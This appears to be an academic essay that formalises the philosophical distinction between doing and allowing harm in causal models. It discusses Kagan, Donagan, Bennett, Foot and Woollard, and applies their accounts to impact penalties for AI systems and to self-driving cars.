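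In the notation of causal models, let X be the agent's conduct, x₀ doing nothing, and H the harm that actually occurred. Then

- she does harm if (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x₀] ¬H;
- she allows harm if (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x₀] H and, for some other value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬H.

The condition on x′ means that she could have prevented the harm. The philosophers' proposals differ in what they substitute for the intervention X ← x₀. None mentions duties or norms, so they all seem to pass the independence test. That is much of their appeal, but they have trouble sorting cases correctly.

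### Removing the agent

The simplest proposal, which Shelly Kagan considers, is to ask whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. This works for ordinary drownings. If an attacker pushes a man's head under water and he drowns, he would have lived if the attacker had never existed, while a man who falls into deep water and cannot swim would have drowned anyway.

Kagan's counterexample is about a king whose younger brother has squandered his inheritance. The brother begs for food, the king refuses, and the brother starves. The king plainly lets him die. But if the king had never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. Let N = 1 if the king exists, T = 1 if the younger brother has the throne, F = 1 if the king feeds him, and S = 1 if he starves:

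T = 1 − N
S = (1 − T) × (1 − F)

In fact N = 1 and F = 0, so S = 1. Setting N to 0 makes T = 1 and S = 0, so by this test the king kills his brother. The model makes the mistake easy to find, because in it the king's existence affects his brother through the throne as well as the food, and only the food has to do with his refusal. If we instead set F to 0, meaning that he gives no food, the brother still starves, so the king only allows it.

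*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* discusses another of Kagan's cases, in which the king stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. She is better off than if he had never existed, so by the test, he does her no harm. The remedy suggested in the paper is to ask about the particular harm, the wound, rather than her overall welfare. The formula of Richens and colleagues has the same weakness. If being unhurt is worth 1, having a wounded leg 0.8 and being dead 0, and the default is that the king does nothing at all, the harm is max{0, 0 − 0.8} = 0. To get the right answer, the modeller must represent the rescue and the stabbing by separate variables and change only the stabbing, which gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

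Imagining that the agent exists but is somewhere else also changes too much, as Bennett shows in *Negation and Abstention*. A vehicle is rolling towards a cliff, and a man who could stop it by putting a rock in its path doesn't do so. He allows its destruction. But suppose someone else started it rolling only because she saw the man standing there. If he had been absent, the vehicle would never have moved, so by this test he destroyed it.

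Researchers who design penalties for the side effects of AI systems have had to make a similar distinction. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that an early proposal compared the world with one in which the system was never deployed, whereas later work compares it with one in which the system is present but does nothing. These two baselines can differ because a system may influence its surroundings just by being present.

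The absence test can also misclassify doing harm as allowing it. In an example from Frances Howard-Snyder, Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. The victim would have died without Franz, so the test implies that Franz only allowed the death, although he obviously killed the victim.

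### Removing her agency

In 1977, Alan Donagan proposed imagining the agent where she is but without her power to act. Her body and mind go on changing according to the laws of nature, as if she were asleep or in a trance. She allows whatever would have happened in that case, if she could have prevented it by acting, and she does whatever would not have happened. Bennett, who refines the proposal, points out that an agent can allow something while active. The man near the cliff may be making a daisy chain, but the test is still whether the vehicle would have gone over if he had not exercised his agency.

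This deals with the case of the king, whose brother would have starved if the king had been unconscious, and the case of the man near the cliff, whom the fool can still see. It doesn't deal with Franz's case, because Hans would also take over if his colleague Franz were unconscious.

It also makes "doing nothing" depend on what the agent's body would do by itself. Let G = 1 if she exercises her agency, C be the movement she chooses, and Z the movement her body would otherwise make:

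X = G × C + (1 − G) × Z

Removing her agency sets G to 0, so that X = Z. Usually Z is also 0, because people normally stop moving when they stop acting. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample of Bennett's. Henry feels a muscular spasm that would jerk his hand onto a button and set off an alarm. He suppresses it, with difficulty, and the alarm stays silent. Here Z = 1 and C = 0. Setting G to 0 gives X = 1 and the alarm sounds, so on Donagan's account Henry keeps the alarm silent, whereas intuitively he merely refrains from setting it off.

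The silence in Bennett's example harms nobody, but he also gives versions with the vehicle. In one, a man suppresses a spasm that would have shoved the rock into its path. In the other, the vehicle is at rest and he lets a spasm push it towards the cliff. The results depend on whether one holds his body still (X ← 0) or removes his agency.

| | Agency removed (G ← 0) | Body held still (X ← 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
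| He suppresses the spasm that would have moved the rock | Vehicle survives, so he does harm | Vehicle falls, so he allows harm |
| He lets the spasm push the vehicle | Vehicle falls, so he allows harm | Vehicle survives, so he does harm |

Defining "doing nothing" as holding the body still seems to give the more natural answer in both cases. Bennett expects few people to be comfortable saying that the second man merely allowed the vehicle to fall. But he thinks people's judgments about such cases are unsteady, because they normally call something "allowing" with confidence only when several signs of it agree. The spasm examples are contrived, and Bennett half apologises for them, but they show that not using one's agency is different from not moving. The modeller therefore needs to specify which of the two "doing nothing" means in a causal model.

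### Removing this reaction

Kagan's last refinement is to imagine only that the agent did not react as she did. We then don't have to imagine her asleep or absent, but this erases the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Suppose someone watches Maude drown. If he had not refused to save her, she would have lived, so he counts as having done harm, just as if he had pushed her in.

In the formal version, an agent allows a harm only if she could have prevented it, so some alternative x′ must lead to ¬H. If she has just two options, x′ is also the baseline, and the test requires that the baseline lead to H. Since x′ cannot lead to both H and ¬H, nobody ever allows harm. With more than two options, "not reacting as she did" no longer names a single action. The man could have saved Maude, but he could also have whistled. If we then say that he does harm whenever *some* alternative would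 have prevented it, the category of allowing is empty again.

This is the but-for test, which does not distinguish Ann, who pushed Carl in, from Ben, who kept hold of his rope. An inaction baseline can distinguish them only if it picks out one alternative without referring to what the agent actually did.

### Backup causes and other people

Causal models do repair the test's failure with Franz. The case has the same structure as the robbery of Bob's golf clubs, with Franz in place of Alice and Hans in place of Eve. Both actual causation and path-specific harm let us hold fixed that Hans tortured nobody, and removing Franz's act then saves the victim.

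Path-specific harm can repair some other mistakes that actual causation cannot. Actual causation can add cases of doing harm but cannot remove any, because the set of frozen variables may be empty. The king's existence thus remains a cause of his brother's death, however the modeller freezes the throne. With path-specific harm, the modeller can leave out the effect of the king's existence on the succession. T then stays at 0, the brother starves even without the king, and the harm is zero. The same method works for the fool and the vehicle.

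A fixed inaction baseline also helps with the case of the officer who counted as harming his drowning soldier merely by staying on the bank. If inaction is the only permitted comparison and staying on the bank is inaction, there is no alternative to compare it with, so one can freeze Hans without counting the officer as harming the soldier.

Donagan handled cases like Hans's differently. By "the course of nature" he meant what happens without *anyone's* agency between the conduct and its result. With Hans's agency removed too, the victim would survive without Franz, so Franz does harm. But this definition causes trouble when one man starts a fire and another could have stopped him. With everyone's agency removed, there would be no fire, so a simple comparison would imply that the second man started it. Donagan said instead that the second man neither started the fire nor allowed it to start.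 Bennett thought it better to remove only the agency of the person whose conduct is in question.

A third option is to hold other people's acts at their actual values in the causal model. Hans then does nothing and the arsonist still lights his fire, so Franz does harm and the second man allows it. Similarly, to measure how harmful an act is in itself, Richens and colleagues recommend leaving out causal routes that run through other agents. This cannot be a general rule. If Ann hires a killer and we hold his shot fixed, the victim dies whether or not she hires him, so her part in the murder counts as zero harm.

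*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* proposes a different repair, applying the tests to the fact about the agent's behaviour instead of to the harm. If the assassin Sassan had never existed, it would not be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling the trigger is an action. It would still be true that he did not shoot Baxter, the second assassin, so not shooting Baxter is an inaction. Baxter's readiness to kill does not affect either result. The king's refusal is correctly classified as an inaction, because a king who never existed would have given his brother no food. Henry's not pressing the button is also an inaction, because it would still be true that he did not press it if he had never existed.

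### A car already in motion

In the philosophers' examples, inactivity has an effect only through a spasm, but with vehicles inactivity has effects all the time. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a straight road towards a pedestrian. Its software could brake in time but sends no command, and the car hits him. Let B = 1 if the software brakes and H = 1 if the car hits him, so that H = 1 − B. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt and 0 otherwise. Whether the software harms him depends entirely on what counts as its doing nothing.

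| Default | Pedestrian under the default | Harm of driving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software sends no new command | Hit | max{0, 0 − 0} = 0 |
| The software brakes | Unhurt | max{0, 1 − 0} = 1 |
| The software sends no commands all day, so the car stays in the garage | Unhurt | 1 |
| The software sends no commands after taking over from a human driver at speed | Hit | 0 |
| The software loses power, and the brakes come on automatically | Unhurt | 1 |

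In every row the car behaves the same way and kills the same man. Lindner and colleagues describe most of this problem. Some penalties for side effects compare the system's behaviour with inaction from the start, others with inaction since the previous moment. A car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, so the second baseline is unsafe, and the first is also unsafe when the system takes over a car that is already moving. How long the system does nothing matters too. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such penalties, points out that the period has to be long enough for delayed effects to appear. If the software does nothing for a tenth of a second and then brakes, the pedestrian may well be unhurt.

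The last row shows that Donagan's baseline depends on how the car is engineered. Beckers and colleagues mention a standard under which a self-driving car that gets no response from its driver flashes its lights, slows down and stops. A manufacturer could design a car to stop in the same way if its software failed. On Donagan's account, a car with this safety feature would do harm by driving into the pedestrian, while a car without it would only allow harm by doing the same thing, which seems absurd.

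If the default is that the software sends no new command, the test gives the wrong answer in an easy case. A human driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and doesn't brake kills the pedestrian, and nobody would say the driver merely failed to save him. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* observes that people have a clear sense of this distinction for traditional vehicles but not yet for self-driving ones, and argues that there must still be some constraint against self-driving cars doing harm. Such a constraint would be nearly useless if it never applied to a car that held its course.

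A disastrous default also hides other harms. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a car is on a winding road, where sending no command means crashing. The system therefore incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The paper suggests "following the road" as a better default but says that such a default is hard to define without reference to the particular task. Following the road also wouldn't help the pedestrian, who is standing in it.

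Braking gives the right answer for the driver, but its choice as the default needs a justification. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself, and they regard finding one for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem. This aim is sensible for an engineer but less useful for defining harm, since one would have to know which policies are harmless before calculating any harm. It also counts too much as doing harm. Suppose a passer-by has a remote control that could stop the car. If the default for him is also to brake, then by not pressing the button he does as much harm as the driver.

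A defender of inaction baselines can distinguish the driver from the passer-by by including more of the driver's conduct. Let V = 1 if someone sets the car in motion. Then

H = V × (1 − B)

This equation has the same form as the one for Carl's drowning, with V corresponding to the push and B to the rope. The driver controls both variables. If he does nothing, V = 0 and B = 0 and the pedestrian is safe, so he does harm if he hits the pedestrian. The passer-by controls only B, and the car still hits the pedestrian if he does nothing, so he allows harm. This distinction doesn't require choosing braking as a default.

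This version also works better when a crash is unavoidable. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard discusses a driverless car that can either continue into five pedestrians or swerve, and argues that differences between such cases and those with human agents affect how the distinction between doing and allowing applies. Suppose swerving would kill one person and braking would come too late to save the five. If the default is to send no new command, continuing has a harm score of zero and swerving has a score of one. The scores are the same if the default is to brake, because the five would still die. They become five for continuing and one for swerving only if the default is never to have set off, which matches Foot's description of a trolley driver who must choose between killing five and killing one.

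But it is unclear how far back the baseline should go. Suppose a man invites Carl to a picnic by the river, Carl slips in, and the man doesn't throw him a rope. If the baseline removes everything the man did that day, Carl stays at home and lives, so the man counts as drowning him. Going back further eventually means asking what would have happened if the agent had never existed, and the king's brother is on the throne again. Going back also doesn't help with software that takes over a moving car, because the software didn't set the car in motion.

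The test has a related problem when applied to facts about behaviour. If the car's software had never existed, it would still have sent no braking command, but it would not have driven into a pedestrian. The first fact makes the car's conduct an inaction and the second makes it an action, so someone still has to decide which fact explains the death.

### Bennett's objection

Even if a baseline sorted every case correctly, we would still need to explain why the sorting matters. Bennett accepts that if a person's agency played no part in causing something bad, she did not act wrongly. He thinks that people slide from this to a different idea, that she has less to answer for if the bad thing *would have* happened without her agency. In Bennett's words, only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I didn't" seem significantly like "I had nothing to do with it". If Ben had been asleep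 on the bank, nobody could have blamed him for Carl's death. But he was awake, saw Carl and kept hold of the rope. Carl dies either way, but that doesn't make Ben as innocent as he would have been asleep.

He says that people who think Donagan's distinction matters morally should give reasons, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it is irrelevant. He adds that Donagan himself didn't appeal to it when defending moral absolutism against Bennett's criticism, where it would have been useful.

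A defender can reply, as Quinn did about Smith and Jones, that Ben needn't be innocent, because he may have had no justification. This removes the confusion but doesn't supply the missing reason. Frances Kamm's account of letting die, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes closer to supplying it. When an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and Kamm thinks people have a stronger claim to what they have independently of an agent's current efforts. On this view, the purpose of the baseline is to measure what the victim loses, not to excuse anyone. Carl's utility would have been 1 if Ann had done nothing, so she took from him something that he had without her help. It would have been 0 if Ben had done nothing, so Carl lost only what Ben could have given him.

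I think this is the best answer available, though it gives up some of the doctrine. Kamm accepts that some killings share these features and treats them as morally equivalent to letting die, so on her view the moral difference does not strictly depend on whether the agent does or allows harm. Her reason also leaves some of the hard cases open. The owner of the vehicle near the cliff would have kept it without any effort by the man with the spasm, but only because of that man's leg. The pedestrian's life now depends on whether the driver brakes, although few people would describe braking as helping him.

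## Bennett: positive and negative facts about behaviour

Bennett's own account of doing and allowing starts from the explanation of the harm, rather than from a comparison of the agent's conduct with inaction or any other single alternative. At the last moment when Ben could have thrown the rope, some facts about his surroundings help to explain Carl's death, such as the depth of the water and Carl's inability to swim. They don't guarantee that Carl drowns, because Ben might still save him. Bennett asks for the weakest fact about the agent's conduct that completes the explanation, which means the least informative fact that guarantees the harm when added to the facts about the surroundings. If Ben turned and walked home, that fact would guarantee the harm, but it is more informative than necessary, because the fact that he didn't throw the rope is enough to complete the explanation.

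Ann's case is different because no fact about what she didn't do guarantees that Carl ends up in the water. The explanation has to include the fact that she pushed him. On Bennett's account, an agent does harm if the weakest fact that completes the explanation is positive, and allows harm if it is negative.

In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) wants a distinction with no moral content in its definition, so that any moral importance would have to emerge later. This is in effect the independence test, and he thinks the ordinary words fail it. For example, whether someone "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was her job.

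Bennett therefore needs to explain what makes a fact negative, and he can't rely on whether the sentence stating it contains the word "not". In *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983), he imagines that English had a verb "to ose", meaning not to close. A crossing keeper who left a gate open would then have osed it, and his failure would sound like an action. Replacing R with Q = 1 − R likewise made Ben's failure to throw the rope look like an action.

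Bennett's solution is to picture all the ways the agent could move at the relevant moment, including keeping still, as points in a square. A fact about the agent's movements covers the points that would make it true. It is negative if it covers nearly the whole square, and positive if it covers only a small part. "Ann pushes Carl" is positive because few of Ann's possible movements would push him. "Ben doesn't throw the rope" is negative because nearly all of Ben's possible movements would make it true, whatever verb one uses to state the fact.

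The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler version of this account, in which an agent does harm if most of the ways she could have behaved would have avoided it, and otherwise allows it. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, since most of the other things she could have done would have left it alive. If she leaves it in the path of a car, she allows its death, because most of the alternatives would have left it there too. The two versions agree because the weakest fact that guarantees the harm is that the agent moved in one of the ways that lead to it.

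### Counting movements

To put this into a causal model, give Ann and Ben a hundred possible movements each, all with equal weight. Let A be Ann's movement and B be Ben's, and suppose that three of Ann's movements would push Carl in and four of Ben's would get the rope to him:

P = 1 if A is 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise
R = 1 if B is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise
D = P × (1 − R)

For an agent whose movement is X, the share of movements that lead to the harm H is

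s = Σ w(m), summed over every movement m for which (M, u) ⊨ [X ← m] H,

where w(m) is the weight of movement m, here 1/100. If H occurred and s is less than 1, the agent could have avoided it. She does harm if s is close to 0 and allows harm if s is close to 1. Bennett accepts that when neither part of the square is much larger than the other, his question has no answer.

| | Movements that lead to Carl's death | s | Result |
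| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann pushes Carl in | 3 of 100 | 0.03 | Does harm |
| Ben keeps hold of the rope | 96 of 100 | 0.96 | Allows harm |

These results don't require specifying a default action. The calculation compares Ben's conduct with everything he could have done, so it doesn't matter whether "doing nothing" means being absent, being unconscious or holding still. It also doesn't matter what Ben was doing while he failed to throw the rope.

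Giving P and R more values also lets the equations distinguish Ann from Ben. When each variable had only two values, renaming one value of R made Ann's push and Ben's failure interchangeable. Now three of Ann's movements lead to the death and 96 of Ben's do, and renaming the movements can't make those numbers equal.

### Where the weights come from

But they do so only because of how finely the modeller divided the movements. Suppose he merges Ann's 97 harmless movements into one value, "doesn't push", and her three pushes into another. The new model predicts Carl's death just as well, but if the two values have equal weight, s is 0.5 and there is no verdict. The same happens in Ben's case.

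The verdict on Bennett's best-known example depends on how the modeller divides and weights the options. Henry is in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. If he keeps perfectly still, the dust will settle and close a tiny electric circuit. Any movement will prevent this. In Quinn's version, the circuit sets off an explosion that kills a man called Bill. If Henry has a hundred equally weighted movements and stillness is one of them, s is 0.01, so he does harm by keeping still. If the modeller recodes the variable as "still" or "moving", with equal weights, s is 0.5 and there is no verdict. If the weights instead reflect how likely each value is, and Henry is so drowsy that he would stay still nine times in ten, s is 0.9 and he allows harm. In all three models Bill dies if Henry keeps still and lives if he moves, so the weights must come from outside the causal structure.

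Bennett bases these weights on the physics of movement. Two descriptions of how a body moves have equal weight if they are equally specific. For example, "it drifts north-east at 5 miles an hour" and "it drifts south-west at 7 miles an hour" have equal weight if their margins of error are the same. Their specificity can be compared because there are objective measures of space and time. The method wouldn't work for colours, since nobody knows whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue".

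Bennett pairs each fairly specific way of producing the result with an equally specific near miss, rather than counting individual movements, which wouldn't help because there are infinitely many ways of throwing a rope and of not throwing it. Each way of getting the rope to Carl has a counterpart in which Ben throws it slightly too far to the left, so the near misses take up as much of the square as the rescues do. The square also has to include the throws to the right, the throws that fall short and all the movements that look nothing like a throw, so the rescues must occupy a small part of it.

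These weights involve no moral judgment, but other weights might. Bennett considers basing them on probability or difficulty and says he couldn't make either work. Probability fails because if Ann were so determined to kill Carl that she had a 90% chance of pushing him, s would be 0.9 and her push would count as allowing his death.

A case about money suggests a more tempting alternative. Bennett's accountant mistakenly believes that he should sign away a tenth of Bennett's income to provide a village with a well, and Bennett phones to stop him. Only a few movements of Bennett's hand or larynx would stop the accountant, so Bennett's account classifies the phone call with doing harm. Many people would say instead that Bennett simply didn't give the village his money. One could get this result by listing what Bennett could do with the money (buy bonds, build a swimming pool, give it to his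 children, give it to the village) and weighting these options equally. Bennett finds this natural, but he found no basis for such a list that didn't rest on prior moral judgments. The independence test is meant to detect this dependence on moral judgments, which here comes from the weights instead of a default.

Woollard (2011), in *Most ways I could move*, also criticises the physical weighting, arguing that Bennett's way of comparing sets of movements is unsatisfactory and proposing another. Bennett himself regards the measure as the most vulnerable part of his analysis. He finds it suspicious that the measure takes account of arm swings and foot shoves but not of betraying, sharing or keeping faith, the things he thinks make conduct important. He discusses an alternative in *Positive/Negative* (1995), a chapter of his book *The Act Itself*.

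The difficulty is worse for a machine, because software acts by issuing commands rather than by moving a body. Suppose a self-driving car's software chooses a braking force from 1 to 100, and any force above 20 would save the pedestrian ahead. Twenty of the 100 options would kill him, so s is 0.2, and driving into him with the brakes barely on counts as close to doing harm. If the software instead chooses among 100 messages, only one of which applies the brakes, s is 0.99 and the software counts as allowing harm. The pedestrian dies in the same way in both cases, and the classification differs because of how an engineer designed the interface.

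### Keeping still

Most people reject Bennett's verdict on Henry and the dust. They think Henry lets Bill die by keeping still, but the physical weighting implies that he does harm. Quinn added a second case, in which a motion detector will set off an explosion that kills Bill unless Henry keeps completely still. Almost everything Henry could do would kill Bill, so Bennett's account implies that if Henry waves an arm, he merely allows the death.

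| | s | Bennett's account | Common judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Henry keeps still and the dust settles | 0.01 | Does harm | Allows harm |
| Henry waves at the motion detector | 0.99 | Allows harm | Does harm |
| A man keeps still while sitting on someone's chest | 0.01 | Does harm | Does harm |

Quinn points out that moral judgments follow the common classification. It seems permissible for Henry to keep still and let the dust settle if this is the only way to save five other people, but not for him to save five by setting off the detector.

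Bennett replies that people assume keeping still is always one of the many ways of not affecting a result, because in most situations it is. He also tries to shift intuitions by imagining a case where keeping still is hard. If Henry sweats and strains to keep still because he wants the circuit to close, it feels as though he makes it close. Ordinary use of the word "allow" proves little, because people also say that a man who kicks a rock out of a vehicle's path "allows" the vehicle to roll on, although he plainly does something to it.

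The example of straining Henry gives Bennett less support than he needs, because it can't show whether people are following his test or Donagan's. If Henry must exert himself to keep still, he would have moved had he not exercised his agency, so Donagan's test also classifies his stillness as doing. Bennett acknowledges this and uses the agreement between the two tests to weaken the intuition about immobility. The example of waving at the motion detector is even harder for him to explain. He expects judgments to be unsteady when the tests disagree, as they do here if Henry would otherwise have kept still. Yet few people would hesitate to say that Henry kills Bill by waving.

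Bennett has a better reply to the claim that nobody can do anything by doing nothing. In his third case, a man finds himself sitting on another person's chest. Any movement would relieve the pressure enough for her to breathe, but he keeps still and she suffocates. This seems to be killing, so keeping still isn't always a way of allowing harm.

The example answers that objection to Bennett but creates a problem for counting movements. The man on the chest and Henry in the dust each have only one movement that leads to death, yet people judge them differently. No weighting of movements can separate them unless it gives stillness a different weight in the two cases. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Howard-Snyder suggests instead that physical force runs from the agent to the victim in typical cases of doing harm but not in typical cases of allowing it.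 The man's weight presses on the victim's chest, while Henry exerts no force on Bill. In her example, someone keeps still and watches a raccoon eat his food, though ringing a nearby bell would scare it away. Even if he were so closely surrounded by bells that any movement would ring one, he would still only be letting the raccoon eat.

### Sassan and the second assassin

Howard-Snyder's other objection doesn't depend on immobility. Sassan shoots Victor while Baxter stands ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Suppose Sassan could move in a hundred ways. In two of them he would shoot Victor, and in three he would save Victor by shooting Baxter. In the other 95, Baxter would kill Victor. Victor dies in 97 of the hundred, so s is 0.97 and, on Bennett's account, Sassan merely lets him die. Howard-Snyder says that it is impossible to find a clearer case of killing. The torturer with a colleague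 ready to replace him raised the same difficulty for tests of inaction.

Bennett answered that the relevant harm is Victor's death *at a particular time*. If Baxter would have needed a second longer, only two of Sassan's movements lead to Victor's death by then, and s falls to 0.02. Howard-Snyder replied with a version of the story in which Victor is exposed for only a fraction of a second and Baxter has a faster gun, so Victor would die at exactly the same moment whoever shot him. Describing the harm as death from *this* bullet doesn't help, because Baxter might have a switch that fires Sassan's gun. Describing it as being killed *by Sassan* assumes what Bennett's account was supposed to establish.

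Howard-Snyder is right about this, because in each of her revised stories a narrower description of the harm either fails or begs the question. But the problem comes from Bennett's use of simple counterfactuals, and holding Baxter's inaction fixed solves it. Victor then dies under only two of Sassan's possible movements, and s is 0.02 whenever Baxter would have fired.

The repair in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, which tests the agent's behaviour instead of the harm, also works for Bennett's count. Under the resulting definition in a causal model, we first use actual causation to find which fact about the agent caused the harm, then count the movements that would have made that fact true. Sassan's shot caused the death, and two movements would have produced the shot, so he does harm. Ben's not throwing the rope caused Carl's death, and 96 movements would have been ways of not throwing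 it, so he allows harm. This definition corrects the verdict on Sassan and still needs no default. It doesn't change the verdicts in the two Henry cases, which have no backup cause to hold fixed.

### Why Bennett thinks the distinction doesn't matter

Bennett thinks his distinction obviously has no basic moral significance. If Ben is to blame for leaving Carl to drown, he is no less to blame because 95 other movements would also have left Carl to drown. Bennett argues that the same holds for killing and letting die. Letting someone die is being negatively relevant to their death under further conditions, such as knowledge and responsibility, that only make it worse. Killing is being positively relevant to a death, excluding some ways of doing so, such as hiring a killer, which is no better than killing. So if negative relevance is no better than positive relevance, letting die is no better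 than killing.

Bennett also offers an explanation of why so many people think otherwise. Requirements to do something are usually harder to satisfy than requirements not to do something, because they confine a person to a small part of the square, where every movement may be burdensome. Bennett compares being banished *to* Liechtenstein with being banished *from* it. People are also less likely to know about harms they could have prevented. For example, a woman who dies in a fire might have lived if someone had telephoned her at midnight, but nobody had reason to call. Bennett thinks difficulty and ignorance excuse people who do harm as well as people who allow it.

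To test this, he constructs two stories about a village that needs a well. In one, he could pay for it with 10% of his income but doesn't. In the other, he is about to lose 10% of his income and can recover it only by suing for a trust fund that would otherwise pay for the well. He invites readers to vary how much the money matters to him and how much the well matters to the village. He expects their judgments of the two stories to change together, so that whatever makes the lawsuit disgraceful also makes keeping the money disgraceful. This is a fairer test than comparing two murderers, since a small moral difference can be hard to see when both acts are very wicked. But the trust fund makes the second story an unusual case of doing harm, because the villagers lose money that they don't yet have and that he has a legal claim to. Someone who thinks the doctrine protects what already belongs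 to people could accept Bennett's judgment about the well and still condemn Ann more than Ben.

Philosophers who appeal to rights can answer that doing harm violates a right and allowing it usually doesn't. Bennett doesn't dispute this use of "right", but he asks why violating a right should be worse than the corresponding failure to help. He complains that nobody has explained how a distinction with no moral force of its own gains it in this context.

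### Woollard's defence of positive and negative facts

*If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) offers an explanation of this kind. Woollard uses Bennett's distinction between positive and negative facts in a different analysis of doing and allowing. She doesn't commit herself to his way of drawing the distinction, but argues that it matters even as he draws it. She starts from the idea that a person's body belongs to him only if he has special authority over its use. A requirement to make a positive fact true puts his body at someone else's disposal. In the example, requiring Ben to rescue Carl leaves him 4 permissible movements out of 100, while requiring Ann not to push leaves her 97. Counting movements, which Bennett thought irrelevant to blame, therefore shows how much freedom each requirement takes away.

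Bennett could reply that this is the difference in burden he has already acknowledged. The two ideas differ slightly, because throwing a rope may burden Ben very little and still be a demand on his body for Carl's benefit. But the argument from freedom gives odd results for Henry. Requiring him to disturb the dust leaves him 99 movements, while requiring him not to set off the motion detector leaves him only one. If freedom of movement were all that mattered, it should be easier to justify setting off the detector than letting the dust settle, and people think the opposite.

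Woollard's second argument concerns the victim. When the relevant fact is negative, many different ways of behaving would have led to the same harm, so the agent's precise conduct matters little to whether it occurs. She concludes that, other things being equal, such a fact isn't part of the sequence leading to the harm. When the fact is positive, the harm depends on the agent behaving in one of a few specific ways, and the agent's behaviour intrudes on what belongs to the victim. This argument addresses the victim's position, which the argument from freedom leaves out. But it is less convincing as a reply to Bennett, who could ask again why the number of alternatives should decide whether one person has intruded on another.

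### A formula from an opponent of the doctrine

Bennett's account translates most directly into a causal model, though he rejects the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. It shows that a definition can distinguish Ann from Ben without a default or any moral input, if one accepts the physical weighting of movements. His count classifies the push and rope cases correctly, but he denies that the distinction it draws matters morally. A formula's success in ordinary cases therefore isn't evidence that it captures what matters morally.

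The doctrine may still be true, because where the count and the ordinary distinction disagree, as they do about the motion detector, moral judgment follows the ordinary distinction. So even if the count has no moral weight, the distinction people use may have some. Bennett's argument about killing and letting die also doesn't cover Sassan. Bennett sets aside killings by negative relevance, such as starving a baby, because they are also cases of letting die. Sassan's relevance to Victor's death is negative by the original count, but he doesn't let Victor die in any ordinary sense.

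A definition without moral terms can still pick out something morally important. Bennett's own example of a fact that always counts in someone's favour is that they didn't know what their conduct would lead to, and one can define such ignorance without moral terms.

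## Foot and Quinn: harmful sequences and direct contributions

Philippa Foot drew the distinction between doing and allowing harm by looking at the process that led to the harm, rather than by counting the agent's alternatives or asking what would have happened without the agent. *Killing and Letting Die* begins with the thought that particular effects come from particular sequences of events, which is why a coroner can report what somebody died of. Once we know the fatal sequence, we can work out how each person was related to it. Someone who put poison in the victim's drink set the sequence going, and so is "the agent" of the death in Foot's special sense. She concedes that we can't always find a single sequence, as in an old lawyers' example where a traveller goes into the desert after one enemy has bored a hole in his water barrel and another has filled it with brine.

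### Four relations to a harmful sequence

Foot's papers describe four ways in which an agent can be related to a harmful sequence.

- *Initiating* a sequence is setting it going, as Ann did when she pushed Carl into the water.
- *Sustaining* a sequence is keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- *Enabling* a sequence is removing an obstacle that was holding it back, as when someone takes out a plug and allows water to flow.
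- *Forbearing to prevent* a sequence is leaving it alone when one could have intervened, as when someone could stop a leaking tap but lets it run.

Initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm, while enabling and forbearing to prevent are ways of allowing it. Foot mostly asks who initiated a sequence, but *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard 2008) shows why the account also needs sustaining. If a heavy ball is already rolling and Jones gives it the extra momentum it needs to crush a man, he plainly does harm, even though he didn't start it rolling. In a 1985 footnote, Foot explains that someone who sustains a sequence initiates a new stage of it.

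The distinction does not depend on whether the agent moves. In Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by not turning up, and Woollard suggests that he initiates a very short sequence, ending in the spoiled performance, by his omission. Foot counts enabling as allowing, even though it usually requires the agent to do something.

The four relations don't cover diverting a harmful sequence, which Foot treats as a special case because the people in its new path were safe before, yet nobody has started a new sequence. In her view, we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but we may divert a flood to a place where fewer people will drown. Sequences matter to her because initiating one usually violates a right to non-interference, whereas failing to stop one usually doesn't.

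Woollard reduces the account to the idea that an agent does harm if his conduct is part of the sequence that led to it, and allows harm if his conduct isn't part of the sequence but he could have stopped it. This correctly implies that the assassin Sassan did harm when he shot Victor, even though Baxter stood ready to do the same. The sequence that killed Victor ran from Sassan's trigger to the bullet to the wound, and Baxter would have started a different sequence.

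It is harder to say what makes conduct part of a sequence. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, someone allows harm only if the sequence is "appropriately independent" of his behaviour. This independence can't be causal, since it would be odd to say that he allowed something that would have happened in the same way whatever he did.

### Writing the relations as equations

Bennett's vehicle on a slope above a cliff gives an example of each relation. Let S = 1 if the vehicle is already rolling when the agent gets his chance to act, and F = 1 if it has enough speed to reach the cliff. Let A = 1 if he pushes it, B = 1 if a rock blocks its path, and H = 1 if it goes over the edge:

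H = (1 − B) × max{A, S × F}

The vehicle goes over if nothing blocks it and it has either enough speed of its own or a push. The agent can also affect the rock. Let N = 1 if a rock is in the path to begin with, K = 1 if he kicks it away, and L = 1 if he puts one there:

B = max{L, N × (1 − K)}

If he leaves everything alone, A, K and L are all 0.

| | Vehicle beforehand | Agent's conduct | Vehicle if left alone | Foot's verdict |
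| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiating | At rest | Pushes it | Survives | Doing |
| Sustaining | Rolling too slowly | Pushes it | Survives | Doing |
| Enabling | Rolling towards a rock | Kicks the rock away | Survives | Allowing |
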